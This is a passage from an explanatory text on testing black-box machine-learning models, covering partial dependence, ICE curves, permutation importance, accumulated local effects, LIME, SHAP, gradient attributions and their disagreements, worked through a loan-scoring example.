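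*Individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curves show how the output changes for each case separately as one input varies. The assessor makes the same queries as before but doesn't average the results. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced ICE curves because the average curve can hide relationships that differ between cases.

| Applicants | Score with short employment | Score with long employment | Change |
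|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, low debt | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Low income, high debt | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| High income, low debt | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| High income, high debt | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 0.35 | 0.45 | +0.1 |

The applicant in the running example belongs to the fourth row, where long employment would have turned a refusal into a loan. With a thousand cases, the plot has a thousand curves that start at different heights, so many analysts subtract each curve's starting value and plot only the changes. If the component has no interactions involving the feature, all the centred curves coincide. If they differ, there is an interaction, but the plot doesn't show which other feature is responsible. To find out, the assessor would have to colour the curves by income, then by debt. The component may have picked up the interaction by accident in training, so curves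 that differ do not prove that the data contain one.

### Permutation importance

*Permutation importance* measures how much the component's accuracy depends on a feature. The statistician Leo Breiman proposed it in 2001 for random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees. The assessor calculates the component's average error on the dataset, shuffles one feature's column so that each case receives some other case's value, and calculates the error again:

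importance = (average error with the column shuffled) − (average error on the real data)

Because a single shuffle is random, the assessor repeats it and takes the mean. The test normally requires the right answers for the dataset. Without them, the assessor can treat the component's own outputs on the real data as right, and the test then measures how far shuffling moves the outputs. The loan example gives these results, averaged over all possible shuffles of a large dataset:

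| Feature | Mean squared change in score | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.085 | 37.5% |
| High debt | 0.020 | 12.5% |
| Long employment | 0.010 | 12.5% |

Shuffling gives half of the applicants a different employment value. Half of those have a high income, so their scores change by 0.2, and the mean squared change across all applicants is 0.2² × ¼ = 0.01. Debt is twice as important as employment when the assessor measures error in scores, but equally important when the assessor measures error in decisions. A ranking of features therefore means little unless the assessor also reports the error measure. The assessor also can't tell from these numbers that debt lowers scores, or that employment has no effect on half of the applicants.

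An importance score describes only one trained model. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) shows that models with similarly low error on the same data can rely on a feature to very different degrees. So if the lender retrains the component, the assessor has to repeat the test, even if accuracy has not changed.

### Global surrogates

A *global surrogate* is a readable model that imitates the component over the whole dataset. It answers the question of which simple rule comes closest to the component's behaviour. The assessor records the component's output for every case, trains a small tree or an additive model to predict those outputs, and measures how well it does. For numerical outputs the usual measure is the share of variance explained:

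R² = 1 − (mean squared difference between surrogate and component) / (variance of the component's outputs)

For the loan scores, the best additive surrogate is the formula that appeared earlier as a possible replacement for the original:

0.25 + 0.4·I − 0.2·D + 0.1·E

The surrogate's error of 0.05 on every score gives a mean squared difference of 0.0025. The variance of the scores is 0.055, so R² is 95.5%. The surrogate also reproduces all eight decisions, but it wrongly implies that long employment helps everyone. The 0.1 for employment was correct when this formula was itself the model in use, but it is wrong for every applicant as a description of the sealed component. A tree with six leaves would reproduce all eight scores, but an assessor satisfied with 95.5% would have no reason to look for one.

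A high R² can also hide severe treatment of a small group. Suppose the component took a further 0.2 off the scores of the 1% of applicants who live in one district. A surrogate that captured everything except this penalty would still explain more than 99% of the variance. An assessor should therefore look at the surrogate's largest errors as well as its average error. (Local surrogates, such as LIME, imitate the component only around a single case.)

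### Queries about cases that do not occur

All eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common, so every query so far has described a realistic person. In most real datasets, features are correlated, and changing one feature while keeping the others fixed can produce an *off-distribution input*, one unlike anything the component was trained on. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes pregnant men as common as pregnant women in the test inputs. Nothing in training determined what the model should output for pregnant men, so its outputs for them are arbitrary.

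The tax feature T from the previous section equals I for every applicant in the data. The three versions of the loan formula score these applicants identically but have very different partial dependence curves.

| Income and tax terms in the formula | Partial dependence rise for high income | Partial dependence rise for higher tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3·I | +0.40 | 0 |
| 0.15·I + 0.15·T | +0.25 | +0.15 |
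| 0.5·I − 0.2·T | +0.60 | −0.20 |

The rises for income include an average of 0.1 from the interaction with employment. Each row describes its formula correctly, but half of the queries used to compute each average are about applicants who have a high income and don't pay the higher rate, or who pay it without having a high income. The data contains no such applicants. An assessor who expects the tax rules to change would want to know about these differences, but they could mislead one who wants to know how the component treats today's applicants.

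Hooker and Mentch demonstrated the problem on simulated datasets of 2,000 cases, with ten features whose true effects they knew. Two of the features had a correlation of 0.9. Permutation importance for random forests and neural networks ranked these two above three other features with the same effect, and often above a feature whose effect was 20% larger. When all the features were independent, the rankings were correct. Linear models ranked the features correctly in both conditions, because they extend the same straight line into regions without data. The failure therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model, a combination that is very common in practice.

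In a smaller experiment that shows how the failure happens, the outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was correlated with x₁, so the cases lay close to a diagonal line. Shuffling moves many cases into the empty corners, such as high x₁ with low x₂. A tree in a random forest outputs the average of the training cases in the same region as the query. A region that covers an empty corner must extend to one end of the diagonal or the other, so some trees average cases where both features are high and others average cases where both are low. The forest's output in the corner therefore depends partly on x₂, which makes x₂ appear important although it has no effect on the outcome. Neural networks fail differently. When a hundred networks were trained on such data, their predictions differed more from each other as the queries moved away from the diagonal.

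In these simulations, "wrong" means different from the process that generated the data. A permutation test correctly shows that the forest responds to x₂ in the corners, but it is a mistake to conclude from this that the forest relies on x₂ for the inputs it will receive in use.

Some global tests avoid this problem. Hooker and Mentch point out that fitting an additive surrogate to the component's outputs on real cases never requires an output for an impossible one. But the three tax formulas produce identical scores on real cases, so the surrogate cannot distinguish between them, and its own training procedure determines how the effect is split between income and tax. An assessor can also confine ICE curves to realistic values by drawing each curve only over the range that is plausible for that case, but this requires an estimate of which combinations are plausible.

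### Accumulated local effects

An obvious way to avoid impossible cases would be to compare real ones, for example by averaging the scores of applicants who earn about €30,000 and then of those who earn about €60,000. But the second group may also have less debt, so the difference would mix the effects of income and debt. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed *accumulated local effects* (ALE), which keeps to nearby inputs without mixing effects in this way. The procedure has five steps:

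1. Divide the feature's range into K intervals, usually with about the same number of cases in each.
2. For each case in an interval, get the component's output with the feature moved to the interval's upper edge and again with it moved to the lower edge, and subtract.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the value x.
5. Shift the whole curve so that its mean over the dataset is zero.

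As a formula, before the last step,

ALE(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(upper edge of k, other features of i) − f(lower edge of k, other features of i)]

where the outer sum covers the intervals up to the one that contains x, the inner sum covers the nₖ cases in interval k, and each case appears in only one interval. An applicant who earns €31,000 might be moved to €30,000 and €32,000 but never to €200,000. The subtraction removes the effects of the other features. If the component computes x₁ + x₂², for example, both outputs contain the same x₂², which cancels. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) describes the method in terms of calculus: differentiating removes the main effects of other features, and integrating recovers the main effect of the feature of interest.

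ALE also needs only two outputs per case, whereas partial dependence needs one per case for each point on the curve. Apley calculates that partial dependence takes 25 times as many queries for a curve with 50 points.

ALE's protection against impossible inputs depends on changing a feature in small steps. The only step for a yes-or-no feature is between 0 and 1, which covers its entire range, so for income and tax in the loan example, ALE would query the same impossible applicants as partial dependence and return the same numbers. Even with a numerical income feature, the ALE curve's slope at low incomes comes from low earners and its slope at high incomes comes from high earners, so the full curve may not describe what would happen to any one applicant whose income rose from the bottom to the top.

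Apley illustrates this ambiguity with a component that multiplies two features, x₁·x₂, where both have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat at zero, while the ALE curve is a parabola, ρ(x₁² − 1). The ALE curve has this shape because, when the correlation is positive, cases with a high x₁ usually have a high x₂, so raising x₁ raises the output. Cases with a low x₁ usually have a negative x₂, so raising x₁ lowers it. The partial dependence curve is flat because it averages over all values of x₂ regardless of x₁, which cancels these effects. Apley considers it unclear which curve is more meaningful, and advises looking at the two features together.

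Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, measured the errors of partial dependence and ALE on simulated data with two features correlated at 0.9. They trained boosted trees on 1,250 cases and compared each method's curve for the trees with its curve for the true function that generated the data. The mean squared error for the first feature was 0.28 for partial dependence and 0.016 for ALE. The partial dependence curve was thus typically off by about 0.5, where the true curve's values have a standard deviation of about 1. When the researchers instead trained a tuned additive model with pair terms, whose form suited the true function, the partial dependence error was only 0.005. As in Hooker and Mentch's simulations, the error depended heavily on how the model behaved where it had no data.

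ALE benefits more from extra data than partial dependence does. Heiß and colleagues also trained on four fifths of the cases and drew the curves from the 250 held out. ALE's error tripled to 0.047, because few cases fell into each interval, while partial dependence's error rose only slightly, to 0.30. With 10,000 cases in total, the held-out errors were 0.005 and 0.18. Most of the remaining partial dependence error was systematic, so averaging over more training runs would not have removed it. The study found no noticeable harm in drawing either curve from the training data, which is useful to an assessor with few cases to spare.

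### Shuffling only among similar cases

*Conditional permutation* applies the same idea to importance scores. The assessor groups cases that are alike in the features correlated with the one under test, then shuffles that feature's values only within each group. If the feature is weight, for example, tall people swap weights only with other tall people, so the shuffled data contain few impossible combinations of height and weight. With many correlated features, however, few cases are alike in all of them, and the assessor has to use groups so broad that shuffling again produces off-distribution inputs.

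What the method gives up is easiest to see in the tax example. Applicants with the same tax status all have the same income status, so shuffling income among them changes nothing, and its conditional importance is zero. The same goes for tax. A component whose scores depend heavily on income would thus appear to use neither feature. The loss is gradual at lower correlations. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, work it out for a linear model in which a feature with variance 1 has coefficient β and correlation ρ with one other feature:

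ordinary permutation importance = 2β²

conditional permutation importance = 2β²(1 − ρ²)

At a correlation of 0.9, conditional importance is only 19% of ordinary importance, although the model's coefficient is the same. Zhu and Apley consider the lower value seriously misleading, because a change in the feature still changes the output by just as much. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, consider it correct, because they think importance should measure the information that a feature adds to what the others already provide. Conditional importance suits a developer deciding whether to stop collecting a feature, who needs to know what it adds. An assessor checking whether a component uses a sensitive feature should not rely on conditional importance, because it can be close to zero for a feature with a large coefficient.

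Borgonovo and colleagues restrict the shuffle by predicting each feature from the others and shuffling only the prediction errors. They first apply a transformation that keeps the new values within the observed range. They tested this method on a dataset of 506 Boston neighbourhoods, with a linear regression that predicted house values and included pairwise interactions. With ordinary shuffling, the most important feature was the share of land zoned for large lots, with an importance of about 220. The variance of the house values is only about 84, so shuffling that feature made the regression far worse than a model that always guessed the mean. With the restricted shuffle, the feature's importance was 0.72.

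A second restricted method, which replaces the feature with an artificial copy that preserves its correlations, gave 54. In theory the two restricted methods agree if the features depend on each other in a particular way. They disagreed here, so either these features do not depend on each other in that way or the dataset is too small to estimate how they do. The true importance is unknown, and an assessor could conclude only that 220 is too high as a measure of what the feature adds. For a neural network on the same data, the importance of access to main roads was about 300% higher with ordinary shuffling than with restricted shuffling. The random forest's scores changed much less, even though forests had performed badly in Hooker and Mentch's simulations. An assessor therefore cannot predict the size of the error from the type of model.

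Zhu and Apley propose calculating importance from accumulated local effects, which avoids inputs far from the data without lowering the scores of correlated features. They tested this on two near-identical features that mattered about equally, training neural networks on 100 simulated datasets of 200 cases each. Permutation importance was about right on average but unreliable for individual networks. Its worst result gave the two features scores of 0.20 and 0.93, compared with 0.20 and 0.38 for the new measure. In another simulation, with 10,000 cases, a neural network, boosted trees and a random forest were equally accurate. Permutation importance ranked one of two correlated features clearly above the other for the network but below it for the forest, while the new measure ranked them correctly for all three models.

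The method's inventors, Zhu and Apley, obtained these results on data they designed, and the results depend on their definition of importance. Borgonovo and colleagues tested two ALE-based measures of their own against the opposite definition. One measure's ranking was far from correct by that definition. The other gave correlated features the same importance as independent features with equal coefficients, as Zhu and Apley's definition requires.

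An assessor can look for the off-distribution problem without settling this dispute. Borgonovo and colleagues do this by plotting the component's outputs on the shuffled data next to its outputs on the real data. In the Boston regression, ordinary shuffling produced a long tail of extreme predictions that disappeared under the restricted shuffle. The comparison requires no additional queries. However, it can miss the problem in a random forest, because a forest averages training outcomes, so its output stays within their range even for an impossible case.

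## Tests that divide one output among its inputs

Global tests summarise how a component treats each feature across many cases. The applicant with high income, high debt and short employment wants to know only why their own score was 0.4. An *attribution* divides that score among income, debt and employment, giving one number for each. Different attribution methods often give different numbers for the same score because they compare the applicant with different things.

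### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, imitates the component near a single case with a small linear model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the case by parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of an e-mail or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Make many variants of the case by removing parts at random. A removed patch of a photograph turns grey.
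3. Submit each variant to the component and record the output.
4. Give each variant the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ is a width that the assessor sets.
5. Select a limited number of parts and fit a linear model of those parts to the outputs, so that errors on nearby variants count most.

The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution. For tables, the software usually changes feature values instead of removing them.

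In the loan example, the assessor can use all eight possible applications as variants and let D² be the number of features that differ from the refused application. Suppose the width σ is set so that each difference cuts the weight to a quarter. The coefficients are then +0.34 for high income, −0.20 for high debt and +0.16 for long employment. The employment coefficient is slightly too low, since long employment would add 0.20 to this applicant's score. A narrower width brings it closer to 0.20. A very large width gives all eight applications equal weight, and the coefficient falls to 0.10, as in the global surrogate. The quality of the fit doesn't help the assessor choose a width, because the linear model explains more than 95% of the weighted variance at every width.

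LIME can still expose a bad component quickly. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave large coefficients to words that included "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism", so the classifier had learned a pattern specific to that collection.

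The method can only reveal rules that can be stated in terms of the chosen parts. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Greying out patches would never reveal that rule, because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. When the method is applied to a score, the features are the players. The assessor starts from the average score of 0.4, as if nothing were known about the applicant, then reveals one feature at a time and records how the expected score changes. When features interact, these changes depend on the order in which the features are revealed, so the method averages each feature's changes over all orders.

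| Order in which features are revealed | Income | Debt | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, employment | +0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Income, employment, debt | +0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Debt, income, employment | +0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Debt, employment, income | +0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Employment, income, debt | +0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Employment, debt, income | +0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
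| Average (Shapley value) | +0.175 | −0.10 | −0.075 |

Short employment lowers the score by 0.10 when the assessor knows that income is high. It lowers the score by only 0.05 when income is unknown, because half of all applicants have a low income and short employment does not lower their scores. The three values add up to zero, which is the difference between this applicant's score and the average.

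The general formula groups the orders by which features come before feature i:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The *value function* v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. For employment and S = {income}, it is 1/6, because only one of the six orders, in the second row of the table, is income, then employment, then debt.

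Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several earlier attribution methods together under the name SHAP. They list three properties that an attribution should have:

- *Local accuracy:* the attributions and the starting value add up to the component's output.
- *Missingness:* a feature that is missing from the case gets zero.
- *Consistency:* if the component changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution doesn't fall.

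Among methods that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three properties. People often cite the proof of this as a reason to prefer SHAP, but the properties don't determine the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be unknown. The choice of value function can change the numbers a great deal.

### The choice of reference input

The table compared the refused applicant with all applicants. The assessor could instead compare the applicant with one person, such as someone with low income, low debt and short employment, whose input is (0,0,0) and whose score is 0.3. An unrevealed feature then takes that person's value. Revealing high income always adds 0.3, revealing high debt always subtracts 0.2, and revealing short employment changes nothing because both people have it. The assessor could also compare the applicant with the people who got a loan.

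| Reference | Reference score | Income | Debt | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.40 | +0.175 | −0.10 | −0.075 |
| The input (0,0,0) | 0.30 | +0.30 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Applicants who got a loan | 0.67 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.13 |

All three rows are correct Shapley values for the same score from the same formula, but each compares the applicant with a different reference. The first row shows why the applicant scored exactly the average, the second why they scored 0.1 more than the person at (0,0,0), and the third why they scored about 0.27 less than successful applicants. An assessor therefore can't interpret a list of attributions without knowing the reference input.

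The choice of reference matters in lending because US law requires a creditor who refuses an application to state the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a US bank's proposal to select those reasons with a variant of Shapley values. In the loan example, high debt would be the only reason listed if the reference were (0,0,0). With either of the other two references, short employment would be listed too. An applicant told only about the debt would not learn that staying longer in their job could get them the loan.

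When features are correlated, the attributions also depend on how the test fills in unknown features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes a *marginal* value function, which fills them in without regard to the known features, from a *conditional* one, which fills them in as they usually occur together with the known features. The two agree if the features are independent, as in the loan example. If we add the tax feature T, which equals I for every applicant but does not appear in the formula, the marginal version gives T zero. The conditional version gives income and tax about +0.09 each, because knowing that someone pays the higher rate reveals that their income is high.

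As with conditional permutation, an assessor who wants to know whether the formula uses tax status needs the marginal version, which ignores the correlation, even though it queries the formula on off-distribution inputs. Someone who reports SHAP values may have used either version. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional expectations, but their general-purpose algorithm assumes that the features are independent, which amounts to the marginal version.

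### Cost and shortcuts

Exact Shapley values require v(S) for every set of features. Three features have 8 sets, but thirty have more than a billion, and each value is itself an average over many reference cases. *Kernel SHAP*, the general-purpose algorithm of Lundberg and Lee, evaluates only a sample of the sets. Like LIME, it fits a weighted linear model to the outputs, but it replaces LIME's nearness weight with

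(M − 1) / [ (number of sets of size s) × s × (M − s) ]

where s is the number of known features. With 15 features, a set of one feature gets a weight of 1/15 and a set of seven gets about 0.00004. The largest weights go to sets with almost nothing or almost everything known, where the effect of a single feature is easiest to isolate. With these weights and every set included, the regression returns the exact Shapley values.

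TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for decision trees without listing every set of features. The route to a leaf depends only on the features along it, so the algorithm can work through the leaves and count the sets that lead to each one. Shapley values also add across trees, so the values for a thousand trees are the sums of the values for each tree. Seet and colleagues point out that this works even for large boosted ensembles and random forests, whereas deep networks need approximations. The calculation is simpler still for a linear model with independent features, where a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, the same product that Eisenberg and colleagues use for their contributions.

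Both LIME and Kernel SHAP rely on random samples, so a second run on the same case gives somewhat different numbers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified this as a source of uncertainty in LIME. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this variation for a random forest that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs than Kernel SHAP. Part of the difference may come from the number of evaluations, since Kernel SHAP used 60,000 per explanation (1,500 sets, each averaged over 40 reference cases) while LIME used 5,000 variants. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also found SHAP more stable than LIME, on synthetic data.

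### Gradient methods

An assessor with access to a neural network's internals can avoid most of these queries by using gradients. Software computes the gradients for all inputs at once by working backwards through the network. A *saliency map* shows the size of the gradient at each pixel of an image, so the brightest areas are where a small change would affect the output most.

The loan formula also accepts fractions, so it has a gradient even though an applicant either has a high income or does not. At the refused applicant's input, the gradient is +0.3 for income, −0.2 for debt and +0.2 for employment. LIME also approaches these values as its width shrinks.

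A gradient measures only the effect of very small changes to the input. If a network's output for "dog" is near 1, it may have levelled off, so changing any single pixel slightly will have almost no effect and the saliency map can be nearly blank over the dog. Gradients also vary sharply between nearby pixels, which makes the maps look grainy. *SmoothGrad* reduces the grain by averaging the gradients from many copies of the picture, each with random noise added.

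*Integrated gradients* deals with the levelling-off by following the output all the way from a reference input x′ to the actual input x. The assessor moves along a straight line between the two, computes the gradient at each point, and averages:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input. In practice, the software approximates the integral with a sum over a few dozen points. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*, because the gradients along the line account for every change in the output between the two ends. An assessor can use this property to check the approximation. If the attributions don't add up to f(x) − f(x′), the line needs more points.

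Integrated gradients gives the refused applicant's three features +0.3, −0.2 and 0 when the reference is (0,0,0), and +0.175, −0.10 and −0.075 when it is (½,½,½), halfway between all the extremes. These equal the Shapley values because the loan formula contains only constants, single features and a product of two different features. The two methods can differ on other formulas. Suppose a component computes x₁·x₂², with both features equal to 1 and a reference of zero for both. Shapley values give each feature ½, while integrated gradients gives ⅓ to x₁ and ⅔ to x₂. Both pairs add up to the output of 1, so completeness is no basis for choosing between them.

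For images, developers often choose a black picture as the reference. Any pixel that is black in the actual picture then gets zero, because its xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. This makes black a poor reference for an X-ray on which a collapsed lung shows up as a dark area. Sarpong and Commey list blurred images and samples from the training data as alternatives, and some later methods replace the straight line with another path. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* and *DeepLIFT* instead pass contributions back through the network layer by layer, using fixed rules to divide each neuron's contribution among its inputs, and the choice of rules also affects the result.

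*Grad-CAM* is a common method for networks that classify images with convolutional layers. Such a layer produces a stack of small grids, and each grid responds to some pattern wherever it occurs in the picture. If Aₖ is the k-th grid, the method calculates

wₖ = average over the grid of ∂(class score)/∂Aₖ

map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ)

and stretches the result to the size of the picture. The weight wₖ shows how strongly the class score would respond to more of pattern k, and the map is bright where the patterns with positive weights occur. Its resolution is low. If the last convolutional layer has a 7 × 7 grid and the picture is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels. The step that replaces negative values with zero also removes any region that counted against the class, and the values don't add up to the output.

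People tend to over-read heat maps by treating whatever object lies under the bright area as a reason for the output. *Feature salience* (2026) tested integrated gradients, four other methods and two procedures that ignore the model on images with watermarks. It attributes the explanations to how much a feature stands out, not to how informative it is for the task. If so, a bright watermark on a map would be weak evidence that the network uses the watermark to classify. Later randomization checks test more directly whether such a map depends on the model.

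### How often the methods disagree

For the refused applicant, the attribution to employment is +0.16 with LIME, +0.2 with the gradient, −0.075 with Shapley values against all applicants, and 0 against (0,0,0). All four are calculated correctly. The positive numbers measure how much long employment would add to the score, and the negative number measures how much short employment lowered it compared with the average, so someone who compared only the signs would wrongly report a contradiction.

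Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanation methods disagree. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought the raw numbers could not be compared between methods, so they compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with which signs.

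The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The amount of disagreement depended heavily on the type of data:

- On a table of seven features about criminal defendants, with a neural network as the model, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. On those cases, a feature that one method ranked high tended to be low in the other's ranking.
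- On news articles, for most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words were the same word in the same position.
- On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked patches of pixels very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues found that methods agreed more on which features were in the top five than on their exact positions. In the first dataset, part of this pattern would arise by chance, because two random top-five lists drawn from seven features share 71% of their entries on average, while only 14% of entries would match in position. The negative correlations are better evidence of real disagreement.

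The gradient methods also split into two groups on the tables. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two groups agreed little with each other. The loan example shows why. The gradient for employment is 0.2, but the applicant's value for employment is 0, so gradient times input gives 0, as does integrated gradients from (0,0,0). The first group measures sensitivity to a change and the second measures a difference from a reference, so an average of the two would measure neither.

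Later studies find similar disagreement. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) averaged LIME and SHAP attributions over a credit-risk dataset. The two top-ten lists shared eight features, but both methods ranked only 20 of the 28 pairs of these features in the same order. LIME's most important feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A lender that used such lists to choose its main reason for refusals could give a different reason depending on the method.

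Pre-processing can also change an attribution. Patel kept the random forest fixed but rounded each person's age to the middle of a range before the forest received it. The study compared any change in the attributions with the noise from rerunning the method. Under Kernel SHAP, the change for age exceeded the noise in all six rounding schemes. Between 45% and 94% of the people had a large change although their predicted class stayed the same. Under LIME, the change exceeded the noise in only two schemes, but this doesn't make LIME more robust, since its larger noise could hide a real change. The ranking of the features hardly changed under Kernel SHAP, so reporting only the order is safer here than reporting exact numbers. An assessor should also record whether the test used the input from before or after pre-processing.

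In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study how retraining a model affects the ranking of its inputs. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable SHAP rankings in 68%. In lending data, for example, income and debt-to-income ratio are often strongly correlated, and two equally accurate models may rely on them in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then differ between the two, so it can't stay the same after retraining. The only way to avoid this conflict is to rank the two inputs as tied.

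The preprint proposes averaging SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models, which gives stable rankings with ties. This is sensible for a developer who wants to know which features matter in the data, but it does not explain an applicant's score, which came from one particular model. The instability found in the survey comes from the models and would remain even if every SHAP value were exact.

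Practitioners have no accepted way to settle disagreements between explanation methods. In an online study by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or gave no way of deciding. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between the methods to the goals of training. This produces a different model, and the methods can agree but still all be wrong about it. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, particularly if the supplier has trained for it. A supplier can also design a component so that tests such as LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations of it.

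Sarpong and Commey propose that anyone who publishes an attribution should report the choices behind it, including the reference, the value function and the path. This would explain many disagreements between methods, since two methods with different references need not give the same result. If two methods share all these choices and still differ, the assessor should suspect noise or a bug. But reporting the choices doesn't show which ones suit a given purpose, and different criteria for judging faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

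### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods, an attribution is not a safe guide to what would happen if a feature changed, although people often read it that way. More income may not raise the score even if income has a positive attribution, and the component may use a watermark whose attribution is zero.

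The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. *Complete* means the same as before, with the average over the reference inputs as the starting point. *Linear* means that if the component is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its curve were the whole component. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem does not cover LIME or the plain gradient.

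It also makes two assumptions. First, the feature varies continuously around the case, and some reference inputs lie outside the small neighbourhood that the user cares about. Second, the component comes from a class of models flexible enough to behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and vary freely outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

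Now suppose that a user wants to decide between two possible behaviours near the case, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income", from the attribution alone. For any decision rule, the theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance, across models, of detecting the second behaviour when it is present. Specificity is its lowest chance of not reporting the second behaviour when the first is present. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both and reaches the limit, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee doing better than guessing.

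A component with income as its only feature shows why. Suppose an applicant's score is 0.4. By completeness, the attribution to income must be 0.4 minus the average reference score. If the reference applicants average 0.3, the attribution is +0.1, and if they average 0.5, it is −0.1. Whether an extra €1,000 would help this applicant depends on the slope of the score curve at their income, which can be upward, downward or flat in either case. Linearity extends the argument to several features, because when the score is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, each feature must get the attribution it would get alone. Since the attribution does not determine the slope, the proof can build a model with any chosen local behaviour and any chosen attribution.

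The yes-or-no loan features don't meet the first assumption, but they illustrate the same mistake. Employment has an attribution of zero when measured against (0,0,0), yet the refused applicant would get the loan if they had long employment.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that completeness and linearity don't make a method informative about local changes. They prove that, for sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient can identify whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while SHAP and integrated gradients may fail. Some recent accounts make the theorem sound broader. Caraker and colleagues summarise it as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although SHAP has both. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

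The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might never produce the awkward models that its proof constructs. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained in the ordinary way on five tables and three image collections. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the effect with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. These results support the theorem's practical warning, though the experiments used small networks and treated single pixels as features, which few users would do.

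The other reply is that SHAP was never meant to predict the effect of a change. It divides the difference between a score and a reference among the inputs, and the refused applicant's +0.175, −0.10 and −0.075 do that correctly. This is a fair defence of the method, and the theorem doesn't contradict it, but it doesn't justify common uses of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival in the trial, an inference the theorem rules out.

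To find out how changing an input affects the output, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and looking at the output. In the loan example, one query with long employment returns 0.6, which answers the question. Continuous features need more queries because the output could jump between the tested values, and the assessor has to assume a limit on how steeply it can change. With such a limit, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would be enough to detect whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%, with more than 90% probability and no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so trying every possible change to a photograph isn't feasible.

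## Tests that search for small changes and sufficient reasons

An attribution shows how far each feature moved a score, but a refused applicant may care more about what change would have got them the loan, or which facts in the application were enough to rule it out. As the formula showed, either low debt or long employment would have got this applicant the loan. The table of eight scores also shows that high debt and short employment together lead to a refusal whatever the income. With thirty features there is no such table, so the assessor has to search for these answers.

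### Counterfactuals as an optimization problem

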